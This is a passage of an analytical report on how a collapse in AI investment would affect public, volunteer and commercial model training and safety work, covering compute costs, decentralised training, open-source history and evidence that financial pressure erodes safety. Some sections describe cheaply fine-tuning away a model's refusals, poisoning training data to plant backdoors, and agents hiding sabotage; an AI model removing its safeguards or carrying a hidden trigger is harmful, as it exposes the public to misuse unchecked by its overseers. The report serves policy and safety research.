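The Transformer is one of the 36. Its inventors ran all their published experiments on one machine with eight chips and used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Eight H100s could do the same amount of computation in under four hours. Nine of the inventions took almost no computation to develop, because many of them are just faster ways to do the same mathematics. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, for example, a method for spreading training across many chips, was developed on machines about as fast as 50 H100s.

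Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced AI, and wanted to know whether legal limits on compute would slow progress. A small university budget imposes much the same constraint, so the results are useful here too. They probably understate the cost of invention, because Barnett could count only published experiments, and successful papers rarely list every failure. If a team made nine failed attempts of the same size for each success, the $8,000 would become $80,000, which many university groups could still afford.

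Testing an invention at large scale is a bigger problem. Barnett usually counted only the compute used for the first paper on a method, although later teams may have used far more to check that it worked in large models. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a university could have invented it without learning how well it worked in large models.

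The study also leaves out closed developers' secret methods and everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. It counts each invention equally, so the cheap half may have contributed much less than half of the improvement.

The compute used for such inventions, excluding those that needed almost none, has been rising about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett notes that the same money buys only about 1.3 times as much computing each year, so the cost of a typical invention nearly doubles annually. If the trend continued to 2028, the median invention would use 10^24 FLOP. That would cost about $1.9 million at the October 2026 price for H100s, not counting any failures.

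A university with a flat budget would soon fall behind on this trend, but the trend comes from a period when leading developers had more compute every year. Barnett points out that researchers who were short of compute would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner. Many small groups already have to work this way.

### What public money can train

Several publicly supported projects train complete language models and publish the weights, training data and code. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, develops OLMo. Researchers at Stanford University started Marin, and two Swiss universities built Apertus with the Swiss national supercomputing centre.

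A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the words and parts of words a model reads. The table applies this formula to recent versions and adds Meta's Llama 3.1 for comparison. The costs assume H100s at $2.74 an hour, running at 40% of their top speed.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Cost of renting the chips |
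|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | May 2025 | 8 billion | 12.7 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | $1.2 million |
| Marin 32B | October 2025 | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | $2.4 million |
| OLMo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | $2.2 million |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | $12 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10^25 | $73 million |

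A national research agency could easily afford any of the public models in this table. Even Apertus, the largest, used about an eightieth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, and leading developers have continued to scale up since.

Some of this work depends on support from companies. Google lends Marin its chips. In August 2025 the NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build open models for science, with slightly more than half coming from Nvidia. A crash that hurt Nvidia could therefore also hurt this project, even though the NSF pays for part of it. Apertus is better protected, because its developers trained it on a supercomputer that the Swiss state had already paid for.

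Europe has other machines of this kind. JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Running at 40% of their top speed, they could train Apertus in about eight days and Llama 3.1 405B in about seven weeks. Training Grok 4 would take some 20 months, and the climate scientists, physicists and others who share JUPITER would have to stop their own work on it throughout. Governments could keep these machines running through a crash for the price of electricity, staff and repairs, but replacing them would require new money.

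In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that began in 2024, gives researchers time on government supercomputers, along with computing donated by companies. A government task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on the resource over six years, but the pilot began with far less. Even the full amount would equal only 16 hours of what Morgan Stanley expects six of the largest AI spenders to spend in 2027.

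After a crash, the same public budgets would pay for more computing. If chip rents halved, training a model like Apertus would cost about $6 million. Universities could do useful research with older chips, since they don't need to outcompete Google. The Bulletin quotes Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy specialist at Princeton University, who makes a sound argument that a glut of three-year-old chips would not let newcomers challenge the largest technology companies, because those companies can afford newer ones.

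### Safety testing and safety research

The public projects publish much less safety testing than frontier developers. Ai2 tests whether OLMo refuses harmful requests, whether common tricks get around the refusals, and whether the model also refuses harmless questions. The Swiss team tested Apertus for bias, toxic language and harmful answers, and checked how much of its training text the model could repeat word for word. Marin's developers warned users of their first 8-billion-parameter model that they had not tuned or evaluated it for safety.

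These tests are mostly standard benchmarks. They do not show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a long cyberattack, two risks that frontier developers' safety frameworks commonly cover. Leaving out tests for these risks is easier to defend while public models are much weaker than commercial ones. European law makes a similar distinction. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk only if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and all the public models in the table fall below that threshold.

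Public models are nevertheless very good for some kinds of safety research. Because the training data are open, a researcher can search them to find where a model learned a dangerous fact, then train a small model without those documents and see what changes. Saved copies from different stages of training show when a behaviour first appeared. Outsiders cannot do this with a model whose developer publishes only its weights, and can do even less with one they can reach only through a paid service. A university could continue this work through a severe crash if it had a few chips and could pay its researchers, though grants for safety research have their own problems.

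Other safety research needs the most capable models. Testing whether AI agents can hide sabotage during a week-long project, for example, requires an agent that can complete one. If Apertus and a model with 80 times its training compute had been trained with the same methods, the time-horizon formula from Whitfill and colleagues implies that Apertus could complete tasks about a seventh as long. The real gap is probably wider, because leading developers also spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

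The access a researcher needs depends on the question. Testing what a frontier model can do may require a version without its usual refusals, which only the developer can supply if the weights are closed. Studying how the model works internally requires its weights or special access to its internal activity. Studying how reinforcement learning changes a frontier model's behaviour would require copies of the model from several stages of training and details of the tasks used, which developers rarely share.

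If a severe crash stopped frontier models from advancing, public projects could slowly close part of this gap. If chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and methods by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8, a project with the same budget as Apertus would match the effective compute of Grok 4's training in roughly three to six years. It would take longer if the crash also slowed progress on methods.

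## What volunteers and open-source projects could carry on

Volunteers could keep running and adapting today's open models through a crash of any size, and they could train small models of their own. They have usually needed someone else's chips or money to train large ones. Linux, the best-known open-source project to outlast the dot-com crash, also depended on companies more than many people assume.

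### Who kept Linux and Apache going

Linus Torvalds began writing the Linux operating system as a student in 1991. A group of website operators put together the Apache web server, which sends pages to browsers, in 1995. Both are open source, so anyone may read, change and share the code.

Companies built around open-source software suffered as badly as other dot-coms. Shares in VA Linux, which sold computers with Linux installed, ended their first day of trading in December 1999 at $239 and fell to around $1 within three years. Eazel, which wrote a file manager for Linux, closed in May 2001, but other programmers kept developing the file manager because its code was already public. Apache, an open-source web server, ran about 60% of websites in early 2001 and about 70% in late 2005, according to the research firm Netcraft.

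The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), argued that self-interest explains much of the unpaid work. A programmer who fixes a fault in Apache may need the fix for a day job. Because everyone can see who wrote it, the fix can also earn the programmer the respect of other programmers and later a better job. After a crash, a reputation is worth less because few employers are hiring, but programmers who have lost their jobs have more time and more reason to show what they can do.

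Lerner and Tirole also expected companies to pay for open-source work when they sell something that goes with it. IBM, which sold servers and consulting, adopted Apache in 1998 in place of its own web server. It also said it would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001, while the Nasdaq was still falling. Much of that money went to marketing and services, but some of it paid a few hundred engineers. Transmeta, a chip company, paid Torvalds a salary throughout the crash.

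Hobbyists were only partly responsible for keeping Linux alive. In its first report on who writes the kernel, the core of the system, the Linux Foundation (2008) found that paid developers had made over 70% of the changes since 2005. Unpaid developers made about 14%, and the foundation could not tell who employed the rest. Red Hat's staff made 11% of the changes and IBM's 8%, so the project could have survived the loss of either company. By 2016, the unpaid share had fallen below 8%.

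Those counts begin after the crash, when companies already relied on Linux. Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf surveyed 684 open-source developers between October 2001 and April 2002, close to the bottom of the market, and found that about 40% were paid for the work. Most of those surveyed worked on projects much smaller than Linux. Hobbyists probably kept thousands of small programs going, while the largest projects relied increasingly on companies with other income.

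### What survival did for security

Software can stay in use for decades without anyone checking it properly. OpenSSL encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a flaw, later named Heartbleed, that let an attacker read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it only in April 2014, when about 17% of secure web servers were vulnerable. OpenSSL then had one full-time developer and received around $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks of the discovery, large technology companies pledged nearly $4 million over three years for OpenSSL and similar projects.

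That money never reached xz Utils, a compression tool that most versions of Linux include. Its only maintainer, Lasse Collin, was unpaid and had written publicly about struggling to keep up. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, while other accounts pressed Collin to share control. Collin eventually did, and in February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could have let an attacker take over many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it five weeks later while investigating why some logins were taking half a second too long. By then, the backdoor had reached only test versions of the main Linux systems.

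Open code did help in this case, because Freund could read it once he was suspicious, but nobody had the job of checking it. A crash would make this problem worse for AI, since companies could cut the staff who maintain shared tools long before they stopped using those tools.

### Four kinds of volunteer work on AI

Volunteers could keep using open-weight models after a crash because, as with Linux, nobody can take back copies that people have already downloaded. But they may not be able to afford to repair those models. A programmer can fix a fault in Linux on a laptop, while fixing one in a model may require training it again.

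| Activity | Hardware | Cost | Best result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running open weights | One gaming graphics card | Under $2,500, plus electricity | Level with the best closed models of about half a year earlier on one index |
| Altering open weights | One data-centre chip | Under $200 | Removing nearly all refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model |
| Training a small model | Eight H100s for three hours | About $66 | A model about as good as GPT-2 |
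| Training a large model over the internet | About 160 data-centre chips at 20 sites | About $0.9 million | A model about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 |

The costs in the last two rows assume H100s rented at $2.74 an hour, the October 2026 price. They leave out staff and failed attempts.

### Running open models at home

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Newer figures suggest a slightly shorter lag. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that a closed model, GPT-5.4, had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer. But two months later,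 according to the investor Tunguz, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 with only 27 billion parameters. Small models had therefore reached the 51-point level about five and a half months after closed ones.

At four bits per parameter, Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 14 gigabytes, so it fits easily on a 32-gigabyte gaming card. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) had forecast that a model running on one such card would take roughly 18 months to match GLM-5.2. By this index, it took two months. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the index may overstate these models' abilities and the lag in everyday use may be longer.

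A modest gap between models can matter more when a project has several steps. On another benchmark, a standard coding test, an earlier open Qwen model that runs on a single card solved 77.2% of the problems in April 2026, and the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 solved 87.6%, according to the technology blog Neoteric (2026). If a project required solving five such problems in a row, and success on each were independent, the open model would finish 27% of projects and the closed one 52%.

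Models run on home computers can also be slow. Tunguz watched one write 993 tokens of reasoning to produce a six-word answer. Classmethod (2026) measured about 108 tokens a second for a similar model on a small Nvidia desktop computer. At that speed, the answer would take about nine seconds. That delay is tolerable for sorting email, but an agent that makes hundreds of decisions would be tediously slow.

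People can run a larger model by pooling their hardware. BigScience's *Petals* software splits a model across volunteers' graphics cards, each of which holds a few layers. It runs Llama 2 70B at up to six tokens a second, which is fast enough for a conversation.

The writer Cory Doctorow argues that free models may be one of the few good things an AI collapse leaves behind, according to *open sourced* (2026), a blog post by poets & processors. This is plausible because the models would cost nothing to keep and little to run. But volunteers did not train the models that have kept home users so close to the frontier. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* found that the index score of the best model a top MacBook Pro could run rose from 10 to 47 in two years, although the laptops hardly changed. The latest models on its list came from Alibaba, Google and DeepSeek.

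The best open models of any size trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. If companies stopped releasing open models after a crash, existing ones would keep working, but home users would fall further behind as closed models improved.

### Altering open models

The usual way to alter a model cheaply is to keep its original weights fixed and train a small set of extra ones. Tim Dettmers and colleagues showed in 2023 that this could adapt a 65-billion-parameter model in 24 hours on one chip. Volunteers use such methods to teach models a specialist vocabulary, a language or a style of answering. These methods add much less to a model's general ability, so after a crash they would not replace new models from companies.

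Fine-tuning works very well for removing safeguards. Simon Lermen and colleagues (2023) spent less than $200 training Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model to stop refusing harmful requests. It then refused only about 1% of the requests in one of their tests. Hobbyists openly publish models of this kind, and some have a large audience. In October 2026 the YouTube star PewDiePie unveiled Ajax, an "uncensored" model for home computers (Downing, 2026, *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*). OpenAI had closed PewDiePie's account over distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Small projects can use distillation to improve their models with answers from expensive ones, and they would lose that source of improvement if a crash closed the companies that run the expensive models.

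### Training small models

GPT-2 cost OpenAI roughly $43,000 to train in 2019. By early 2026, nanochat, an open-source project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, could train a model of about the same quality in three hours on eight H100s. Such models are far too weak for most practical work but good for testing ideas. In 2024, hobbyists competing to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible developed Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot then used a version of it to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

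Many volunteer projects never get that far. CrowdGPT's organisers released *Crowd-v1*, a design with about 657 million parameters, with random weights, hoping that volunteers would train it together.

Two earlier groups went much further because they found sponsors. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat group of volunteers who wanted an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. It trained a 6-billion-parameter model on chips lent by Google and, in 2022, a 20-billion-parameter model on chips from CoreWeave. Two of its founders left to start an AI safety company. In 2023 the group became a nonprofit institute with paid staff and shifted its focus from training larger models to studying how models work.

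BigScience brought together more than 1,000 researchers for about a year, with the company Hugging Face coordinating them. In 2022 they trained BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on a French public supercomputer, using a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. They could not have trained it on their own computers. The project then ended as planned. BLOOM is still free to download, but smaller and better models have replaced it for most purposes.

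### Training large models over the internet

Ordinary training links thousands of chips that exchange data after every step. Home connections are much too slow for this. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years if every update were sent in full over a typical home connection, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

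The solution is to communicate rarely and send little. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way, in repeated rounds:

1. Each site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. It trains alone for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get an update.
4. It compresses the update, keeping only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers and rounding each to two bits.
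5. It uploads the result, and a validator chooses which sites' updates to use.
6. Every site downloads the chosen updates, averages them and applies the average, so all the copies match again.

Compression would lose most of what a site had learned if the site threw the remainder away. Each site therefore saves it and adds most of it to the next update:

sent = compress(update + 0.95 × remainder)

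new remainder = update + 0.95 × remainder − sent

Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. A block of 4,096 numbers compresses to 896 bits from 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. An update for the whole model shrinks from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Exchanging updates took an average of 70 seconds a round, so the chips spent about 94% of their time training.

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind. It was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which implies about 5 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) thought people would have enjoyed using such a model in 2023 or 2024 but that it looked old-fashioned in 2026.

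Anyone could join, but each site needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Renting those would cost about $39,000 a month at the September 2026 price, so few participants could have been hobbyists. Participants earned tokens on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. In April 2026 the company behind the model, Covenant AI, left Bittensor and accused Bittensor's founder of cutting off the company's income, according to the news site Unchained. The token lost more than 15% of its value that day. A general fall in risky investments could stop such a project more quickly than a company with paying customers.

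BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan for a much larger run on the same network. Such plans are weak evidence until somebody publishes a trained model. A large model can also perform poorly. Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers. The company later said in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it would move from proving the method worked to improving performance.

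#### Using home computers

A 72-billion-parameter model does not fit on one gaming card during training. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by splitting a model into seven stages and giving each computer only one. Text passes through all seven stages in turn, and the system compresses the signals between them about 100-fold. Every 20 steps, computers working on the same stage average a random 5% of their weights in the background, so none of them has to stop and wait.

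From May to June 2026, the company Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days with help from 330 contributor machines. For each unit of computing power, the system processed 63% as much text as H100 chips in one data centre would have. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run.

The Pluralis run is the best evidence that people will volunteer. Contributors tried to join from 612 internet addresses, but only 208 got in because the run accepted about 60 machines at a time. Pluralis also ranked contributors publicly, which fits Lerner and Tirole's argument that reputation helps motivate open-source contributors.

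But the run relied heavily on its organiser. Pluralis supplied 44 machines, about two fifths of those processing the model at any one time. Contributors' machines had a median of 504 gigabytes of memory, far more than a normal home computer has, so many were probably workstations or rented servers. The run used 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost about $60,000 on rented H100s. A group with that much money would find it far easier to rent the chips than to organise a run like this, especially if a crash made them cheaper.

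Training models over the internet makes more sense for people who already own idle hardware. *Unextractable Protocol Models (2026)* describes an earlier group of volunteers who used consumer machines to finish a training run in 22 days that would have taken one server with eight data-centre chips over three months.

### How far internet training could grow

The compute used to train the largest models over the internet grew about 20-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubts that this will happen before 2030, because the organisers would struggle to collect enough chips.

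Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, is the largest volunteer computing project to date. At its peak speed, it could have trained a model with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the compute used for GPT-4 or Llama 3. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than Grok 4 used. But Bitcoin pays its participants, so its size shows how much equipment a profitable network could attract, and volunteers might not contribute as much.

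Splitting training across more sites also makes it less efficient. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre.

If a severe crash froze frontier training, growth of 20-fold a year would close a thousandfold gap in a little over two years. That pace would probably not last. The trend began with tiny experiments, and Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times the compute of Consilience, a run that began the year before. Investors also pay many of the engineers who develop these systems. Volunteers could keep using the published code after a crash, but fewer people would be available to improve it and nobody would be obliged to run the network.

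### Which safety practices volunteers follow

Projects that train models over the internet take some precautions against bad contributors. The validator for Covenant-72B tests whether an update improves the model on a sample of text, penalises contributors who appear to have copied others, and limits the influence of any single update. Pluralis checks that each machine is running unmodified software and can expel one that misbehaves.

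These checks might not stop somebody as patient as Jia Tan. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could create a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean text was in the training data. A model with a backdoor can perform normally on ordinary text, so a test of average performance could miss it. Freund could read the suspicious code in xz Utils, but nobody can reliably find a backdoor by reading billions of weights.

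The checks also do little to protect the public from the finished model. Lidin and colleagues' main results cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, but don't include tests of dangerous abilities. Volunteers can run free automated safety benchmarks cheaply, but they can rarely afford to hire biologists to judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon, or security specialists to spend weeks trying to misuse it. The lack of expert testing matters most when a hobbyist removes the refusals from a company's open model that is only months behind the frontier, because the company tested the original but probably nobody has tested the altered version.

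Volunteers cannot enforce rules on people who download their models. BLOOM's licence bans a list of harmful uses, but BigScience had no way to see what users were doing. Covenant-72B's licence does not restrict use. If someone finds a serious fault, a project can publish a corrected version but cannot make users install it.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training text is more promising, because it does not depend on users' cooperation. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere filtered text about biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute, and the models resisted relearning the subject when trained further on 300 million tokens about it. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The method helps only people who train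 a model from scratch, which few volunteers do.

Pluralis proposes to keep control of a model by never letting anyone hold all of it. The network could then refuse harmful requests or exclude a user, which is impossible once weights are public. But outside researchers could not study the whole model, and that access is one of the main safety benefits of open weights. The 2026 run did not fully test the idea, because Pluralis had its own machines in all seven stages and stored copies of the model as it trained.

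Governments would also find it harder to supervise training that is spread over many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training (2025)* notes that large data centres are easy to detect and belong to only a few organisations. So far, the largest training runs over the internet have each had a company writing the software and organising the participants, so a regulator would have somebody to contact. If a crash closed that company, volunteers could carry on with its code and weights but might have nobody responsible for fixing security flaws.

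## What financial pressure does to safety work inside companies

Volunteers can rarely afford expert safety testing, so after a crash most of it would still be up to the companies that train the largest models. A lack of money could make those companies less careful, but a crash could also reduce the competition that rushes them. Studies of airlines, factories and other businesses mostly find that financial pressure makes safety somewhat worse, especially at small or heavily indebted companies.

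### Why pressure could work either way

Safety spending usually pays off late. Suppose a project would save a developer $100 million in five years. If the developer borrows at 7%, that saving is worth about $71 million today. At 15%, roughly what buyers of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds want, it is worth about $50 million. A $60 million project is therefore financially worthwhile at 7% but not at 15%, even though it prevents the same harm.

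A company close to failure also has less to lose. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and a $100 million test would remove the risk. For a developer worth $100 billion, skipping the test means an expected loss of $500 million, so the test is worth its price. A developer worth $2 billion can lose no more than that, because its owners are not liable for the rest. Its expected loss is only $20 million, so it would spend more on the test than it would expect to save. If the disaster happened, other people would bear the remaining $48 billion of damage.

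A crash could also relieve pressure to rush safety tests by weakening competition. A developer that expects a rival to release a better model next month has good reason to shorten its tests. If the rival has run out of money, the developer can take longer. Victor Bennett and colleagues found in 2013 that New York garages testing car emissions were more lenient when they had more competitors nearby, since drivers could take their business elsewhere. But a crash would help only if it removed enough rivals. After a moderate crash, several rich developers would still be competing, and each might see a chance to win customers from those that had failed.

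Customers could also reward care, since a business that cuts its AI budget may keep the supplier it trusts most. This would protect safety work that customers notice, such as preventing a model from leaking data or deleting files, but would do less for tests of whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about Anthropic's plan to sell shares, argues that the market rewards only visible safety work. Anthropic won public attention in early 2026 for refusing to let the US military use its models without limits. Although SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, had lowered Anthropic's score twice, the company's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. This rise is weak evidence, because Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that investors might have ignored almost anything else. But the argument is plausible,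 since few customers read safety frameworks.

### Evidence from airlines, factories and polluters

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accidents of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of sales) in the previous year. It controlled for flight length, experience, foreign routes and changes that affected every airline at once, such as better aircraft. When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical variation, its accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower. At early-1980s accident rates, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

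The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it is unlikely to exist just because well-managed airlines were both profitable and careful. Among the smaller airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with roughly 2% to 3% fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. The accident figures are too imprecise to prove this difference, but reports of less serious incidents support it. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may watch them more closely.

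If AI developers are like airlines, a funding crash would threaten safety at a start-up much more than at Google. But airlines have a stronger interest in safety than AI developers. An accident can destroy an airline's own plane and frighten its customers, whereas much of the harm from a misused AI model would fall on people who aren't the developer's customers.

Later research suggests that the danger may be greatest when a company is close to its financial target. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, reports that Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel similarly found higher injury rates at companies that barely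 met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at those that comfortably beat them or missed them completely. A manager who is slightly short of a target can reach it by postponing training or repairs, but one who is certain to miss it gains little by doing so.

Anthropic has faced such forecasts since it went public in November 2026, and OpenAI plans to follow in 2027. Even a mild crash could therefore affect safety, because a listed developer might struggle every quarter to meet a target just out of reach. Private ownership can relieve this pressure. In 2017, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought companies, although such buyouts usually add debt.

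#### Injuries at work

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched injury records from individual US workplaces with the accounts of the companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. Injuries rose by 5.6% in the year after a typical increase in a company's debt relative to its assets. This effect is larger than earlier estimates of the safety gain from a workplace joining a union or from an inspection that ends in a fine.

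Indebted companies may be more dangerous for reasons other than their debt. Heavy machinery, for instance, is both risky to use and easy to borrow against. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore also studied three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the oil price. They compared affected companies with similar unaffected ones before and after each event. They estimate that a typical rise in cash flow reduces the injury rate by about 8% to 12%. The three events mostly affected different companies, so some other cause is unlikely to have produced the same result each time.

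Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. Cohn and Wardlaw found that most companies do not track it. The problem is worse for AI developers. Workplace injuries are common enough for a manager to notice an increase, and employees can ask for higher pay if the work is dangerous. Some of the disasters that frontier developers test for have never happened, so a developer that cut its tests might get no warning.

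By contrast, an earlier study of workplaces by Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt broke fewer safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw note that its sample was small, and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule that inspectors check. An AI developer could likewise keep publishing every report its safety framework requires while giving the people who write them less time to look for problems.

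*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces become more dangerous after a company breaks the terms of a loan, because its creditors can then press for cost cuts. This risk is greater for SpaceX, which has borrowed $40 billion, than for developers that raise most of their money by selling shares.

#### Recalls, pollution and bankruptcy

Financially weak companies also sell more faulty products. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of default, were more likely to recall products and had more frequent and more serious recalls. The study used two sudden falls in industries' cash flow to check that debt came before the faults. A recall is fairly similar to the discovery of a dangerous fault in a released AI model. A developer can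 correct or withdraw a model on its own servers much faster than a carmaker can repair a million cars, but it cannot recall open weights.

Pollution is probably the closest comparison, because a factory's neighbours bear much of the harm. In a 2022 study of US companies, Qiping Xu and Taehyun Kim found that those with trouble raising money released more toxic chemicals. The effect was stronger where regulators and other outsiders paid less attention, which suggests that companies weighed the cost of cleaning up against the likely cost of getting caught. It is much harder for outsiders to measure how carefully a developer tested a model than to test a river for chemicals, so financial pressure might have a larger effect in AI.

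Bankruptcy may do less damage than the struggle to avoid it. Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios (2013) found that airlines mishandled more baggage and ran late more often when in financial distress, but that service was better in bankruptcy than in distress. A US bankruptcy court can let a company stop paying old debts while it keeps operating, which frees money for the business. A neocloud might benefit in the same way. A frontier developer would have more trouble, because its researchers could leave within weeks and take their knowledge of how to test its models with them. Poor testing is also harder for customers to notice than lost baggage, because a badly tested model can seem to work well.

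Most measured effects are modest, around 5% to 12% for a typical change in a company's finances. A funding crash would be a much larger shock, though nobody knows whether the effects would grow in proportion. Increases in minor injuries or flight delays are also weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

### What has happened to safety teams

Technology companies cut many safety jobs in 2022 and 2023, after interest rates rose and share prices fell. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 left the company with about $13 billion of new debt. Within weeks Twitter dismissed about half its staff, including nearly all of the team that studied bias in its algorithms. Australia's online safety regulator later reported that by May 2023 the number of trust and safety staff had fallen by 30%, and the number of safety engineers by 80%, from 279 to 55. Musk said the company as a whole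 had lost about 80% of its employees. Safety engineers therefore lost jobs at about the same rate as staff overall, while moderators, most of whom worked for contractors, kept more of theirs.

Meta and Microsoft cut safety-related teams when they weren't short of money. Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022, a year in which it made $23 billion in profit. Microsoft reduced its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven in 2022 and dismissed the rest in March 2023, while it was investing billions in OpenAI. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. The newsletter *Platformer* reported that a manager had told the ethics and society team that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. Seven salaries are a tiny expense for Microsoft, so competition explains this decision better than cost does.

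These cases come from news reports that focused on safety teams, so they do not show whether those teams lost a larger share of their jobs than other teams did.

Frontier developers have closed safety teams even when money was plentiful. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more intelligent than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week to check OpenAI's o3 model, while GPT-4's testers had been given up to six months. OpenAI also disbanded its small mission alignment team in February 2026 and moved its members to other work. That month, former xAI employees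 told *The Verge* that little safety work remained there.

A company can close a safety team and continue the team's work elsewhere in the organization. In late 2025, for example, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. Still, companies closed these teams while they had plenty of money, and there is no comparable record of what frontier developers do when money is scarce.

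### What safety work costs

Some safety costs are about the same for each model no matter how many people use it. They include evaluations, which measure dangerous abilities, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The report Anthropic published with its Fable 5 model in June 2026 was 319 pages long, which gives some idea of the work involved. The company also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and pays outsiders who find weaknesses in its filters.

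Other safety costs grow with use, such as running filters that check prompts and answers for dangerous content and paying staff to investigate suspicious accounts. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that an experimental set of filters added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model. By January 2026 it had a version that added about 1%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that the filters then in use made up close to 5% of the cost of running some models.

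Delay is also a cost, because a finished model earns nothing while it waits for tests.

#### A worked example

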